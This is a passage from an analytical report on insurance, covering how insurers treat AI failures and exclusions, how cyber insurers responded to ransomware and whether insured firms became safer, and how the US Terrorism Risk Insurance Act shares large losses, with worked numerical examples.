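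| Physical perils, such as a robot injuring someone | Defective output harms a third party | General, product or motor liability |
| Adversarial exploitation, such as deepfakes | Payment fraud; data breach | Crime, cyber |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Outage at an AI provider | Cyber |

An outage is the easier case for insurers. Suppose 2,000 insured companies run their customer service on one provider's model, and each loses $5,000 for every hour without it. The provider goes down for 48 hours. If the companies' cyber policies cover failures at outside suppliers after an eight-hour waiting period, insurers owe each company $200,000 for the remaining 40 hours, or $400 million in all. The outage has a clear start and end, and the claims arrive within weeks on one kind of policy.

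Some outages would be harder to classify. Anthropic's model Fable 5 had been available for three days in June 2026 when the US government forced its withdrawal. It returned on July 1. A company that depended on the model would have lost the service even though nothing had broken. The company's insurer could argue that a government order is not a "system failure".

A defect that nobody notices can do more damage. Suppose an update makes the same model misread one tax rule, and 2,000 accounting firms use it to prepare returns for several months. Tax authorities discover the errors over the next three years, and each firm owes its clients $300,000. Most of the $600 million total falls on professional liability policies. If a smaller company built the accountants' software on the model, that company's technology E&O policy may have to pay too. Cyber insurance probably pays nothing, because no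 system went down and nobody broke in.

An insurer that tracks its dependence on AI providers only in its cyber policies would miss this loss. Laux and colleagues find that cyber teams now handle most insurers' questions about AI. Proving the cause would also be difficult. S-RM's technical director warned that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct what a model did, so an accountant who kept no record of their questions and the model's answers might struggle to show that the model was at fault.

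Insurers also could not expect to recover much from the provider. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other providers have similar terms. The main exception is that several providers protect their customers against intellectual property claims. If each accounting firm paid $20,000 a year for the model, the insurers together could recover at most $40 million of the $600 million.

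The current exclusions fit this problem poorly. Verisk's three exclusions apply only to general liability, so they would not affect the accountants' claims. An exclusion like Berkley's would remove all $600 million of those claims, but it would also remove claims for ordinary mistakes. If one accounting firm in a hundred makes a separate AI error each year, also costing $300,000, the expected claims are $6 million, or $3,000 per firm. An insurer can pool those losses, and could cover them while limiting its total payments for any one provider's failure.

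Leung and colleagues expect such limits, or exclusions for failures at a provider, to appear before any larger scheme for sharing AI losses. These terms will be hard to write. Insurers can identify a hurricane by its name, date and measured strength, but they have no agreed way to decide when a defect in a model began or which bad answers belong to the same event.

### The new AI policies

A small but growing group of insurers covers AI explicitly. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The policy pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed level on a measure such as error rate. Armilla, an agency backed by insurers including Chaucer and Axis, covers hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for harm by AI agents if the customer passes an audit against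 AIUC's own safety standard. Testudo started selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026. In June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines.

These products show that insurers will cover some AI risks and prefer those they can inspect. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers companies that build or run their own generative AI, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Mosaic insures some software that contains AI but declines to cover large language models, which its head of European cyber insurance called "too much of a black box" (Wilkins, *Mind Your P's and C's*).

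The limits would be enough for many small companies, but even $50 million is less than half the cyber cover that the average large American corporation buys. The biggest developers need far more cover than any insurer sells. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in late 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the book case alone. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

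A high limit for one customer doesn't solve the problem of many customers relying on the same model, and specialization can make that problem worse. AI losses are a small share of a general insurer's total, which also includes losses from fires and car accidents. An insurer that sells only AI policies may find that most of its customers depend on the same three or four models. It can pass the risk on to reinsurers, but a reinsurer that backs several such companies faces the same concentration. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from one model's failure.

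### How courts may read the exclusions

The AI exclusions may bar fewer claims than they appear to if courts read them as strictly as New Jersey judges read the war exclusion in Merck's policies. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft safety instructions for a ladder, then edits and approves them, and a customer follows an incorrect instruction and falls. The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the company would argue that it arose from bad instructions, which an employee had checked and could have written without help.

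Berkley's wording leaves less room for that argument, because any use of AI is enough to trigger the exclusion. A court might still hesitate to apply it literally, because if nearly every professional uses AI for some part of the job, the exclusion could remove most of the cover the customer paid for.

Insurers that add an AI exclusion at least avoid the mistake of Merck's insurers, who relied on outdated wording. Insurers whose policies don't mention AI may have weakened their position, because a customer can now point out that a standard AI exclusion was available and the insurer chose not to use it.

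No court has yet issued a leading decision on these clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected the first such decisions to involve errors and omissions (E&O) and directors and officers (D&O) policies, which have the broadest exclusions and which many of the lawsuits about companies' use of AI fall under.

### Whether exclusions will slow the use of AI

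In the CSIS report, Allen argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". Companies often refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have insurance. He gives the example of oil shipping in 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Most ports require tankers to be insured, so Iran's exports fell sharply. He fears that broad AI exclusions could have a similar effect by accident. He would prefer insurers to keep offering cover on condition that customers manage AI well, as they did with fire safety.

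Insurers answer that exclusions help to keep cover available. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk that the premium doesn't pay for "might just walk away" from the customer. A company with an AI exclusion still has insurance for fires, falls and faulty products, and it can try to buy AI cover separately. Competition should also restrain insurers, since a policy with a sweeping exclusion is harder to sell. But some in the industry think the clauses can go too far. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of the broker Marsh said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

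The evidence so far doesn't support Allen's stronger claim. McKinsey found that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2026, up from 78% a year earlier. That rise came before most exclusions could take effect, so it can't settle the question. But most small companies use computers without any cyber insurance. Tankers are different because ports check their insurance before letting them unload. AI exclusions are most likely to slow adoption where customers make a similar check, such as when a hospital requires its software suppliers to carry liability insurance that covers AI.

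Demand for separate AI cover is also weaker than surveys suggest. More than 90% of the buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums. But the head of the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty thinks it may take real losses before businesses pay for it (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

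The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to grow as the one for cyber did. Insurers first sold narrow cyber policies with low limits in the late 1990s, then excluded digital losses from general liability policies while specialists built a separate product. Allen accepts the comparison but notes that this process took about twenty years. He thinks AI insurance needs to develop faster because a defect in a shared model can spread in a way that cyber losses do not. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage suggest that this difference is smaller than he says. They also weaken the case for optimism based on cyber, because that market grew large without solving its own problem of correlated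 losses.

To speed things up, Allen recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed organizations to check how companies use AI, and a federal backstop for the largest losses. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed checkers, sponsored his report. Better data and inspections would help insurers price the risk of separate mistakes and identify customers that rely on the same model. But they would not make 2,000 accounting firms that use that model less likely to claim at the same time.

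## The ransomware losses of 2019 to 2022 and whether insurers made firms safer

A state backstop that works through insurers can reward preparedness only if the insurers do. From 2019 to 2022 they had a strong reason to reward it, because ransomware was pushing up their claims and no government was sharing the cost. They doubled prices, cut cover and began to insist on basic security. Many firms spent more on security to get insured, but there is little evidence that buying insurance made a firm less likely to suffer an attack.

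### How ransomware changed cyber insurance

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. As more companies became able to restore their files from backups without paying, gangs began in 2019 to steal data as well and threaten to publish it. For *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) interviewed 65 people from insurance, security, government and law enforcement about how insurers responded. A workshop on the findings in February 2022 brought the number of participants to 96, all of whom had worked in Britain.

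Before ransomware, according to one underwriter, companies that held little personal data saw no reason to buy cyber insurance. But ransomware could shut down any company that relied on computers, so insurers had to pay for lost income as well as data breaches. In 2020 the industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, rose by more than 25 percentage points to 72.8%, according to the trade magazine Intelligent CISO. That left about 27% of premiums to pay staff, brokers and investors.

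Some ransomware attacks caused correlated losses. In July 2021 attackers struck Kaseya, whose software lets companies manage computers remotely. Eight hundred Co-op supermarkets in Sweden closed because they could not open their cash registers, and thousands of small organizations may have suffered too. But the Federal Insurance Office classifies typical ransomware attacks as attritional, so even a generous backstop for catastrophes would have left most ransomware claims with insurers.

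### Higher prices, less cover and required controls

A participant in the 2022 workshop said premiums had roughly doubled in about a year. Another interviewee's rule of thumb was that customers were "paying twice as much for half the cover", so each dollar of cover cost four times as much. Some insurers also introduced coinsurance or set a lower limit for ransomware than for other losses.

They also began to demand a fairly standard set of security controls:

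- multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password;
- offline backups, which attackers inside the network cannot reach;
- network segmentation, which divides a network so that malware cannot spread freely;
- regular installation of software patches;
- restrictions on controlling computers remotely;
- endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each computer for signs of an attack.

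Insurers drew this list mainly from their own claims. They considered Britain's official standard, Cyber Essentials, too basic for all but small firms. One underwriter described warning customers about a newly discovered flaw during the policy year and withdrawing some or all of their cover if they did not fix it in time.

These demands gave firms a reason to improve their security, but some of insurers' other responses did not. Insurers turned away whole sectors, including schools, local governments and some manufacturers. A broker said it had become almost impossible to find cover for new clients in such sectors, "even when they're best in class". If a school can't get insurance however good its security is, insurance gives it no reason to improve. The smallest firms may have noticed little change. One security specialist pointed out that if a small business has paid £1,500 for a policy,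 it may be cheaper for the insurer to send a new laptop than to worry about the firm's security.

Excluding ransomware could also protect the insurer without making the customer any safer. Tech Monitor describes a company that the insurer Resilience at first refused to cover. The company's broker suggested a policy without ransomware cover, and both sides agreed. A week later, attackers locked the company's staff out of their computers. Resilience had judged the risk correctly, but the company had no insurance for the attack.

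### What happened when prices fell

The Federal Insurance Office reported that by 2022 the market had largely adapted to ransomware and loss ratios were improving. Lower loss ratios are weak evidence that firms became more secure, because doubling premiums would cut a loss ratio from 72.8% to 36.4% even if claims stayed the same. Prices eased from 2023 but stayed closer to their 2022 peak than to their level before 2019.

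Nobody appears to have published data on how strictly insurers applied their security requirements from year to year, but the requirements did survive the first price cuts. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites two surveys from 2024. In Delinea's survey, about 96% of firms had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In Sophos's, 76% had spent more on security to apply for insurance. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit if firms believe insurers require them. The insurer Allianz says it refused to cover an airport partly because the airport lacked MFA for remote access. Lower limits for ransoms also remained common through 2025.

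The Federal Insurance Office collects figures from insurers on what extortion costs them:

| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion losses paid | 641 | 680 | 506 |
| Of which ransoms | 142 | 198 | 139 |
| Extortion losses incurred | 562 | 651 | 863 |
| Legal defense and containment costs paid | 63 | 74 | 51 |
| Legal defense and containment costs incurred | 141 | 111 | 72 |

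The 2025 ransoms came from 2,198 claims and averaged about $63,000 per claim. The office calculates that ransoms make up only about a tenth of total losses, but its total adds paid and incurred losses together. This probably counts some losses twice, because incurred losses normally include payments as well as changes in the money set aside for open claims. Ransoms were between 22% and 29% of the extortion losses that insurers paid.

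The figures do not show that ransomware is becoming less of a problem for insurers. Payments fell by a quarter in 2025, but incurred losses rose by a third, so payments may have fallen only because insurers had more claims still to settle.

### Why insurers may leave security lower

Early supporters of cyber insurance expected it to improve security through prices. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan (2006), in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, argued that firms would protect themselves better to earn lower premiums. In 2001 customers of AT&T's data center could already get a discount. But such discounts require insurers to know how secure each customer is.

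The firm described earlier can spend $60,000 a year to halve a 2% chance of a $10 million loss. An insurer that can't observe this spending can still encourage it by making the firm bear more of any loss. The spending reduces the total expected loss by $100,000 a year, so the firm will spend the money only if it bears more than 60% of any loss. The table compares three policies, each with a premium equal to the insurer's expected claims.

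| Policy | Does the firm buy security? | Premium | Firm's own expected loss | Total yearly cost, with security | Firm's share of a $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cover, security hidden | No | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 35% cover, security hidden | Yes | $35,000 | $65,000 | $160,000 | $6.5 million |
| 90% cover, security verified | Yes | $90,000 | $10,000 | $160,000 | $1 million |

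The policy with 35% cover costs the firm $40,000 a year less on average than 90% cover from an insurer that cannot verify its security, but the firm must pay $6.5 million itself after an attack. A firm that could not survive such a loss would choose 90% cover and skip the security. An insurer that offered only 35% cover would lose this customer to a competitor. Competition therefore gives the firm the insurance it wants at a fair price, but leaves it less secure than it would be without insurance. If the insurer can verify the security, the firm gets both the lower cost and the better cover.

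Formal models reach similar results. *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) finds that an insurer that cannot tell high-risk from low-risk customers offers only partial cover to them. In *Cyber Insurance* (2018), users protect themselves less as their cover increases. The attacker in that model responds by making less effort, so the resulting level of risk depends only on the costs of defense and attack. Weaker protection therefore need not lead to more successful attacks. However, real ransomware gangs have shown little sign of easing off when victims have insurance, and a member of the REvil gang called insured companies "one of the tastiest morsels".

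*Mitigating Moral Hazard in Cyber Insurance Using Risk Preference Design* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) measures moral hazard by comparing what a customer spends on security with what it would spend if the insurer could see everything. But an incident responder told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable security assessment costs at least £15,000, and that most organizations' cyber policies don't cost much more. An insurer could afford an assessment for the firm in the table, but not for a business that pays a £1,500 premium.

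Even an insurer that could observe security perfectly would not capture all of its benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that when one firm improves its defenses, attackers may move on to another. Where firms' systems are connected, better security at one also protects others that may have different insurers, so each insurer has too little reason to pay for improvements. Cyber insurers have so far struggled to coordinate. Researchers have designed contracts that would reward firms for protecting one another, but Pain and Romanosky report that no insurer has yet sold one.

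### From questionnaires to continuous monitoring

Insurers have mostly just asked customers about their security, which is cheap but unreliable. One consultant told Mott and colleagues about an insured company that had installed EDR on all its machines but left it in learning mode, so it did not block attacks. The insurer's form only had a question about whether the company had EDR, so the company could truthfully answer yes. Another insurer sold policies only to customers with backup procedures, yet one customer had not made a backup for eighteen months.

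Insurers can scan a company's systems from the internet instead of relying on the company's own answers, but scans can also mislead. An insurance scan rated one security firm as being at very high risk of ransomware because it had found a network that the firm deliberately left open for training. A consultant at the firm said the scan had missed everything else. Insurers told Mott and colleagues that false alarms were normal and that they checked serious warnings with the customer.

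Defenders of scanning can point to better tools since then. SecurityScorecard, a company that grades firms from A to F using outside data, calculates that firms with an F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with an A. Scans can also run all year, and in March 2024 insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it. But an outside scan cannot establish whether a company's backups work, and companies may be reluctant to give insurers access to their internal systems in case it raises their premiums.

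*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) suggests that the insurer or a partner could also take over prevention, especially for small firms without experts. The insurer would then know what protection was in place because it had arranged it. But customers have to use the service, and in a survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, almost a third did not know that their policy included any free security help.

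Better information improves incentives only if insurers use it. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied data from a large American broker for 2019 to 2022 and summarizes the results in Pain and Romanosky's report. Firms' answers about their own security helped predict whether they obtained cover, but their external security scores did not. The scores also made no meaningful difference to the premiums small firms paid. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping cover, especially for large firms, rather than by charging riskier customers more. The data don't show whether insurers have made better use of monitoring since 2022.

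### Are insured firms safer?

In a 2022 Sophos survey of 5,600 professionals at mid-sized organizations, which Mott and colleagues cite, 89% of those whose organizations had recently suffered a ransomware attack reported having cyber insurance, compared with 70% of the others. This difference doesn't show that insurance made organizations less safe, because victims may have bought it after the attack, and organizations at greater risk have more reason to buy it.

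Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, used SecurityScorecard's grades for 1,500 large American listed companies from October 2022 to October 2023. Companies with cyber insurance tended to be riskier and to suffer more attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that companies were substituting insurance for security. The same pattern would also appear if riskier companies bought more insurance and then did not change their security, and one year of data is not enough to separate these explanations convincingly.

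Ning's results favor the second. In the broker's data, riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance, but buying it did not lead to worse security scores or more incidents.

Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), a study with the University of St. Gallen, makes the most direct comparison of insured and uninsured firms. It uses more than a decade of data on the broker's clients with revenue below $1 billion. The researchers grouped firms whose risk had followed a similar path, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that did not, before and after the purchase, adjusting for year, revenue, number of employees, industry and location. They found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of a ransomware attack.

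This design separates the effect of insurance from the kind of firm that buys it much better than a simple survey does. It still cannot rule out that a firm buys insurance just as something else changes, such as the arrival of a new security chief. Marsh, which earns money by arranging insurance, also goes too far in concluding that buying it "does not increase ransomware risk". Its two-page summary gives no sample size, and a study with too little data can miss a real effect. Ning is also at St. Gallen and used a large broker's data, so the two studies may overlap.

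Marsh's result also does not support the claim that insurance makes firms safer, since it reports no fall in attacks after purchase. A real benefit might not appear in the data, however. Firms may have installed the required controls before buying, to qualify for cover, and much of the data comes from before insurers demanded strict controls. The study also counts attacks rather than their cost, and a good backup does more to reduce the damage than to prevent the break-in.

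There is better evidence that some measures insurers favor are useful. Pain and Romanosky cite another Marsh study, which found that organizations that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack were significantly less likely to make breach-related claims. The study does not show that insurers caused firms to test their plans, and organizations that test them are probably careful in other ways too.

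Mott and colleagues' interviews come closest to showing that cause. Insurance sellers and buyers said firms adopted security controls because they could not get cover without them. But the study had no comparison group of uninsured firms, and many interviewees worked in the industry they were describing. The interviews are good evidence that insurers changed what firms had to do to buy a policy, but much weaker evidence that this reduced attacks.

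### Help after an attack

Insurance may do more to limit the damage from an attack than to prevent one. In the model from *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insured firms make less effort to prevent a breach but more to contain it. This is consistent with insurers giving customers access to investigators, lawyers and negotiators. Such crisis services account for about 52% of claims costs, according to figures in Pain and Romanosky.

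The quality of this help is uneven. Woods and colleagues (2023), as reported by Pain and Romanosky, found that insurers often choose response firms by cost rather than competence. In the United States, a law firm usually runs the emergency hotline because this can protect the victim in later lawsuits. But legal concerns can slow the response and discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong or how to fix it. The victim may then be less able to prevent the next attack, and insurers lose information they could use to advise other customers. Woods and colleagues describe how insured victims respond, so their work cannot show whether those victims do better or worse than they would without insurance.

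Whether insured victims are more likely to pay a ransom is also disputed. Some of the officials Mott and colleagues interviewed thought they were, while insurers said that covering recovery costs gave victims an alternative to paying. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* models the choice and finds that insurance can make payment more or less likely, depending on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the attackers stole sensitive data.

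### What ransomware controls do for correlated losses

The controls that insurers demanded mainly address separate break-ins, though some would also limit a correlated event. Segmented networks and offline backups, for example, would have reduced the damage from NotPetya. But none of the controls would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, which came from a faulty update to Falcon, an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. Requiring EDR could even make such an outage worse. If most customers choose from the same few suppliers, each becomes harder to attack, but a faulty update can stop more of them at once.

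Insurers imposed these controls to stop their own losses, and a backstop can weaken that motive. When Mott and colleagues asked about a government scheme for ransomware, participants doubted that it would help. One said that security had to improve first, because once the government guarantees payment, "cheque books open". That objection is strongest against a scheme that pays for ordinary ransomware claims. A backstop with a high retention would leave those claims with insurers, who would still have a reason to demand MFA and backups. It would give them less reason to care about the risk from a shared supplier, unless the government charged for that risk or made certain controls a condition of its support.

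## The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, the US Treasury pays part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks once those losses exceed high retentions. This can include cyber losses if terrorists cause them. Terrorism insurance has become widely available since the act passed, but the scheme would probably have paid nothing for NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage.

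### Why insurers withdrew after September 2001

Before September 2001, American business insurance policies generally covered terrorism because they did not exclude it. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism.

The September 11 attacks produced claims on property, aviation, liability and workers' compensation policies in a single morning, exposing an accumulation risk that insurers had not priced. Past losses gave them little help in setting a new price. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) quotes an insurance lobbyist who says that terrorists adapt to defenses and that data on attempted attacks are secret.

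The exclusions soon affected other industries. Lenders would not finance a building without terrorism cover, so developers put construction projects on hold, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress feared that rents would rise and economic activity would slow.

State laws forbid insurers from excluding terrorism, even nuclear or biological attacks, from workers' compensation, which pays for injuries to employees. These policies also have no overall limit. An insurer worried about an attack on a tower with thousands of insured workers could reduce its exposure only by no longer selling to their employers.

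### How the act works

Insurers that sell business property or liability insurance must offer to cover terrorism on terms that do not differ materially from those for other losses. They can set their own price, within state rules, and the customer can refuse. The requirement applies to cyber insurance sold within the covered lines of business, but not to professional liability. Because the terms only have to match, an exclusion that applies whatever the cause, such as one for power failures, can also apply to losses from a terrorist attack.

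The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must cause at least $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. The act bars courts from reviewing the secretary's decision.

Insurers' combined losses from certified attacks in one year must also reach a trigger of $200 million before the government pays. Suppose a small insurer with $100 million of premiums loses $150 million in an attack that costs all insurers $180 million in total. Its deductible is $20 million, but the total falls short of the trigger, so the insurer has to pay the whole $150 million.

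Each insurer's deductible is 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year in all the covered lines. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer pays 20% as coinsurance. If an insurer has $1 billion of eligible premiums and loses $700 million in a certified attack, the two divide the loss as follows:

| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million (the deductible) | $200 million | Nothing |
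| Remaining $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Whole $700 million | $300 million | $400 million |

The act caps the scheme at $100 billion of insured losses a year. Above that, the government pays nothing, and an insurer that has met its deductible owes its customers nothing more. This legal limit protects insurers but leaves policyholders to bear the remaining losses. It could matter in a nuclear attack, since one modeling firm's estimates of losses from nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological terrorism run as high as $625 billion.

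### Recoupment, and who finally pays

After an attack, the Treasury recovers money through surcharges on all policies in the covered lines. Customers pay the surcharge even if they declined terrorism cover, and even if their insurer received no federal money.

How much the Treasury must recover depends on the industry retention, which is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles (Federal Register, 2025). For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If insurers' own payments fall short of this figure, the Treasury must recoup federal payments up to the shortfall, collecting 140% of that amount. It may choose to recover the remaining federal payments.

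In the example of the $700 million loss, insurers' payments are far below the industry retention, so the Treasury must collect 140% of its $400 million, or $560 million. The industry retention implies that the covered lines bring in about $290 billion of premiums a year. A one-time surcharge of about 0.2% on those premiums would raise the $560 million, and the insurer's own customers would pay only about $2 million of it.

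A larger attack could leave taxpayers with part of the cost. Suppose insured losses are $90 billion, of which insurers pay $40 billion and the government $50 billion. The insurers' share is $18.7 billion below the industry retention, and the Treasury must collect 140% of that gap, or $26.2 billion. Taxpayers bear the other $23.8 billion unless the Treasury secretary chooses to recover it too, through surcharges capped at 3% of premiums a year.

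The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested how different rules would affect taxpayers after an attack that caused $50 billion of insured losses. Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, reports that under the rules of 2014, when the industry retention was $27.5 billion, taxpayers would have borne $23 billion after mandatory recoupment. Raising the retention to $35 billion would have cut this to $15 billion. Congress would have had to raise the deductible from 20% of premiums to more than 35% to achieve a similar cut. Increasing the insurers' coinsurance made no difference, because it only reduced federal payments that the Treasury would have recovered anyway.

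At the 2026 retention, the Treasury would have to recover everything it paid after that $50 billion attack. A repeat of September 11, at $59 billion, would ultimately cost taxpayers almost nothing. For most plausible attacks, the act therefore works more like a loan to insurers than like government insurance. Commercial policyholders as a group repay the loan plus 40%. This resembles the emergency lending that Jaffee and Russell preferred, except that the insurers that receive the money do not have to repay it themselves.

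Congress has gradually shifted much of the risk to the industry. The deductible was 7% of premiums in 2003, and the original act had no trigger for total losses. In GAO's surveys, most insurers warned that further increases in their share could lead them to reduce cover or raise prices. Those warnings deserve some skepticism, because insurers benefit from federal help and the market adapted to earlier increases. But a higher trigger is a problem for small insurers, as in the earlier example of a $150 million loss.

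### The Ashburn scenario

Each year the Treasury asks insurers what they would pay after a hypothetical attack. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, which also disrupted the cloud services that depended on them. Insurers received details of the location, casualties and property damage, and estimated their losses on policies in force.

They reported total losses of about $14.6 billion. Cyber policies accounted for about $12.9 billion, and property damage and workers' compensation for $1.6 billion. (These estimates add up to slightly less than the total.) Damaged buildings and injured workers cost much less than the losses to companies elsewhere that relied on the data centers.

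The Federal Insurance Office reports results for three groups: foreign specialist insurers, larger American insurers, and captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Combining the groups shows who would pay:

| Payments in millions of dollars | Foreign specialists | Captives | Larger US insurers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | 2,657 | 901 | 1,436 | 4,994 |
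| Private reinsurers, within the deductibles | 1,092 | 1,013 | 1,418 | 3,523 |
| Insurers' coinsurance | 313 | 83 | 243 | 639 |
| Private reinsurers' part of the coinsurance | 66 | 480 | 32 | 578 |
| Federal government | 1,502 | 2,245 | 1,099 | 4,846 |
| Total | 5,630 | 4,722 | 4,228 | 14,580 |

The government would pay about $4.8 billion, a third of the total. It would then have to collect 140% of that, or about $6.8 billion, from commercial policyholders. This would be a surcharge of a little over 2% on one year's premiums.

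The estimate leaves out small insurers, which did not have to answer, and claims under liability policies. Liability claims made up about 12% of the insured losses from September 11.

The government would reimburse captives for almost half of their losses, compared with about a quarter for each of the other groups. The difference was larger in the 2025 scenario, an attack on Newark, New Jersey. Captives would receive $276 million of the $281 million in federal payments, and the larger American insurers would receive nothing.

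This pattern follows from how the act sets deductibles. Suppose two insurers each lose $1 billion on cyber policies in a certified attack. One sells only cyber insurance and earns $200 million a year in premiums. Its deductible is $40 million, so it pays $232 million in all and the government pays $768 million. The other earns $10 billion a year in premiums, mostly from fire, liability and workers' compensation policies. Its deductible is $2 billion, so it bears the whole loss.

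Basing the deductible on total premiums reasonably ties it to what an insurer can afford, but it gives the most help to insurers with large limits and small premiums, including those that have concentrated on a single correlated risk. In its cyber simulations, the Treasury found that some large insurers might receive nothing because their deductibles exceed $1 billion.

### Whether the Treasury could certify a cyber attack

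The Ashburn attack would be fairly easy to certify because it involves physical violence at an American site. If hackers caused the same cloud outage from abroad, cyber insurers might face similar claims without federal help.

Naamane identifies three obstacles to certification. First, an attack must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and stealing data or overloading a website may be neither. Second, it must be part of an effort to coerce the American public or to influence the government by coercion, but many ransomware gangs only want money. Third, the damage must generally occur in the United States, with exceptions for some aircraft and ships and for American diplomatic missions, so an attack on an American company's server abroad might not count.

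Besides the three obstacles, attribution would often matter in practice, although the act's definition doesn't require the secretary to name the attacker. It is hard to show that attackers meant to coerce the United States without knowing who they were. If attribution took as long as it did after NotPetya, insurers would have to handle claims for months without knowing whether the government would share the cost.

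NotPetya would probably have failed the test of intent even if its source had been clear from the start, because its apparent aim was to destabilize Ukraine, not to coerce Americans. The CrowdStrike outage could not have qualified, because it was an accident.

The federal government also pays nothing for a certified attack if the insurance policies exclude it. Many cyber policies exclude attacks by states, but the act has no such general exclusion. It excludes only attacks committed in the course of a war declared by Congress, and even then it covers workers' compensation claims. The table below assumes a policy with LMA5567, the Lloyd's clause that excludes state attacks causing serious harm to a country but still covers computers outside that country.

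| Event | Would the policy pay? | Could the Treasury certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists disable American utilities to force a change in US policy | Yes, unless it excludes infrastructure failures | Yes |
| A foreign state does the same, seriously harming the country | Not for computers in the United States | Possibly, but there would be little insured loss to share |
| Malware aimed at another country spreads to American companies | Usually, unless the attack is part of a war | Probably not, because nobody meant to coerce the United States |
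| A gang demands ransoms from thousands of companies | Yes, up to any ransomware limit | Probably not, because the motive is money |
| A security company sends out a faulty update | Often, after a waiting period | No |

Only the first event fits both the policy and the act well. Snape (2026) also warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that cyberterrorism and policy exclusions could leave companies exposed despite the federal scheme.

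Certification could even hurt some policyholders. A company that declined terrorism cover may have a policy that excludes certified acts. If the secretary certifies a cyber attack that the policy would otherwise cover, the company could lose its claim.

GAO recommended in 2022 that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks need a separate federal response. Neither had completed that assessment when Naamane reported to Congress in September 2025.

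The Treasury has never certified any attack. It did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people but caused relatively little property damage. The scheme's rules are precise, but nobody knows how quickly a secretary would decide a difficult case. It is also uncertain whether Congress would let the Treasury collect from businesses 140% of what it had paid out soon after a national disaster.

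### What free protection does to incentives

The government charges insurers nothing in advance and sets no security conditions for policyholders. From 2003 to 2025, insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover, not counting captives, which is roughly what September 11 cost them in 2024 dollars. They have paid no certified claims. That alone does not show that they charged too much, since the catastrophe they insure is rare. But the government took on part of the risk in those years and received none of the premiums.

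Prices do reflect some differences in risk. Where workers' compensation insurers charged for terrorism in 2025, the charge ranged from 0.3% of the premium in Vermont to 19% in the District of Columbia. This difference gives a company a reason to put its employees in Vermont, but it doesn't reward a company that stays in Washington for improving its security unless its insurer also offers a discount for that.

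Insurers bear losses within their deductibles in full, so the act leaves them a strong reason to offer discounts to customers who take precautions against those losses. Above the deductible, the insurer saves only 20 cents for each dollar of loss that better security prevents. Recoupment doesn't restore the incentive, because the Treasury doesn't lower the surcharge for customers who took precautions. For cyber losses, Naamane mentions a proposal to make federal help conditional on meeting security requirements.

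There appears to be little direct evidence on whether TRIA has changed how much companies spend on security. Researchers know more about what the Act was worth to businesses and how many bought terrorism cover.

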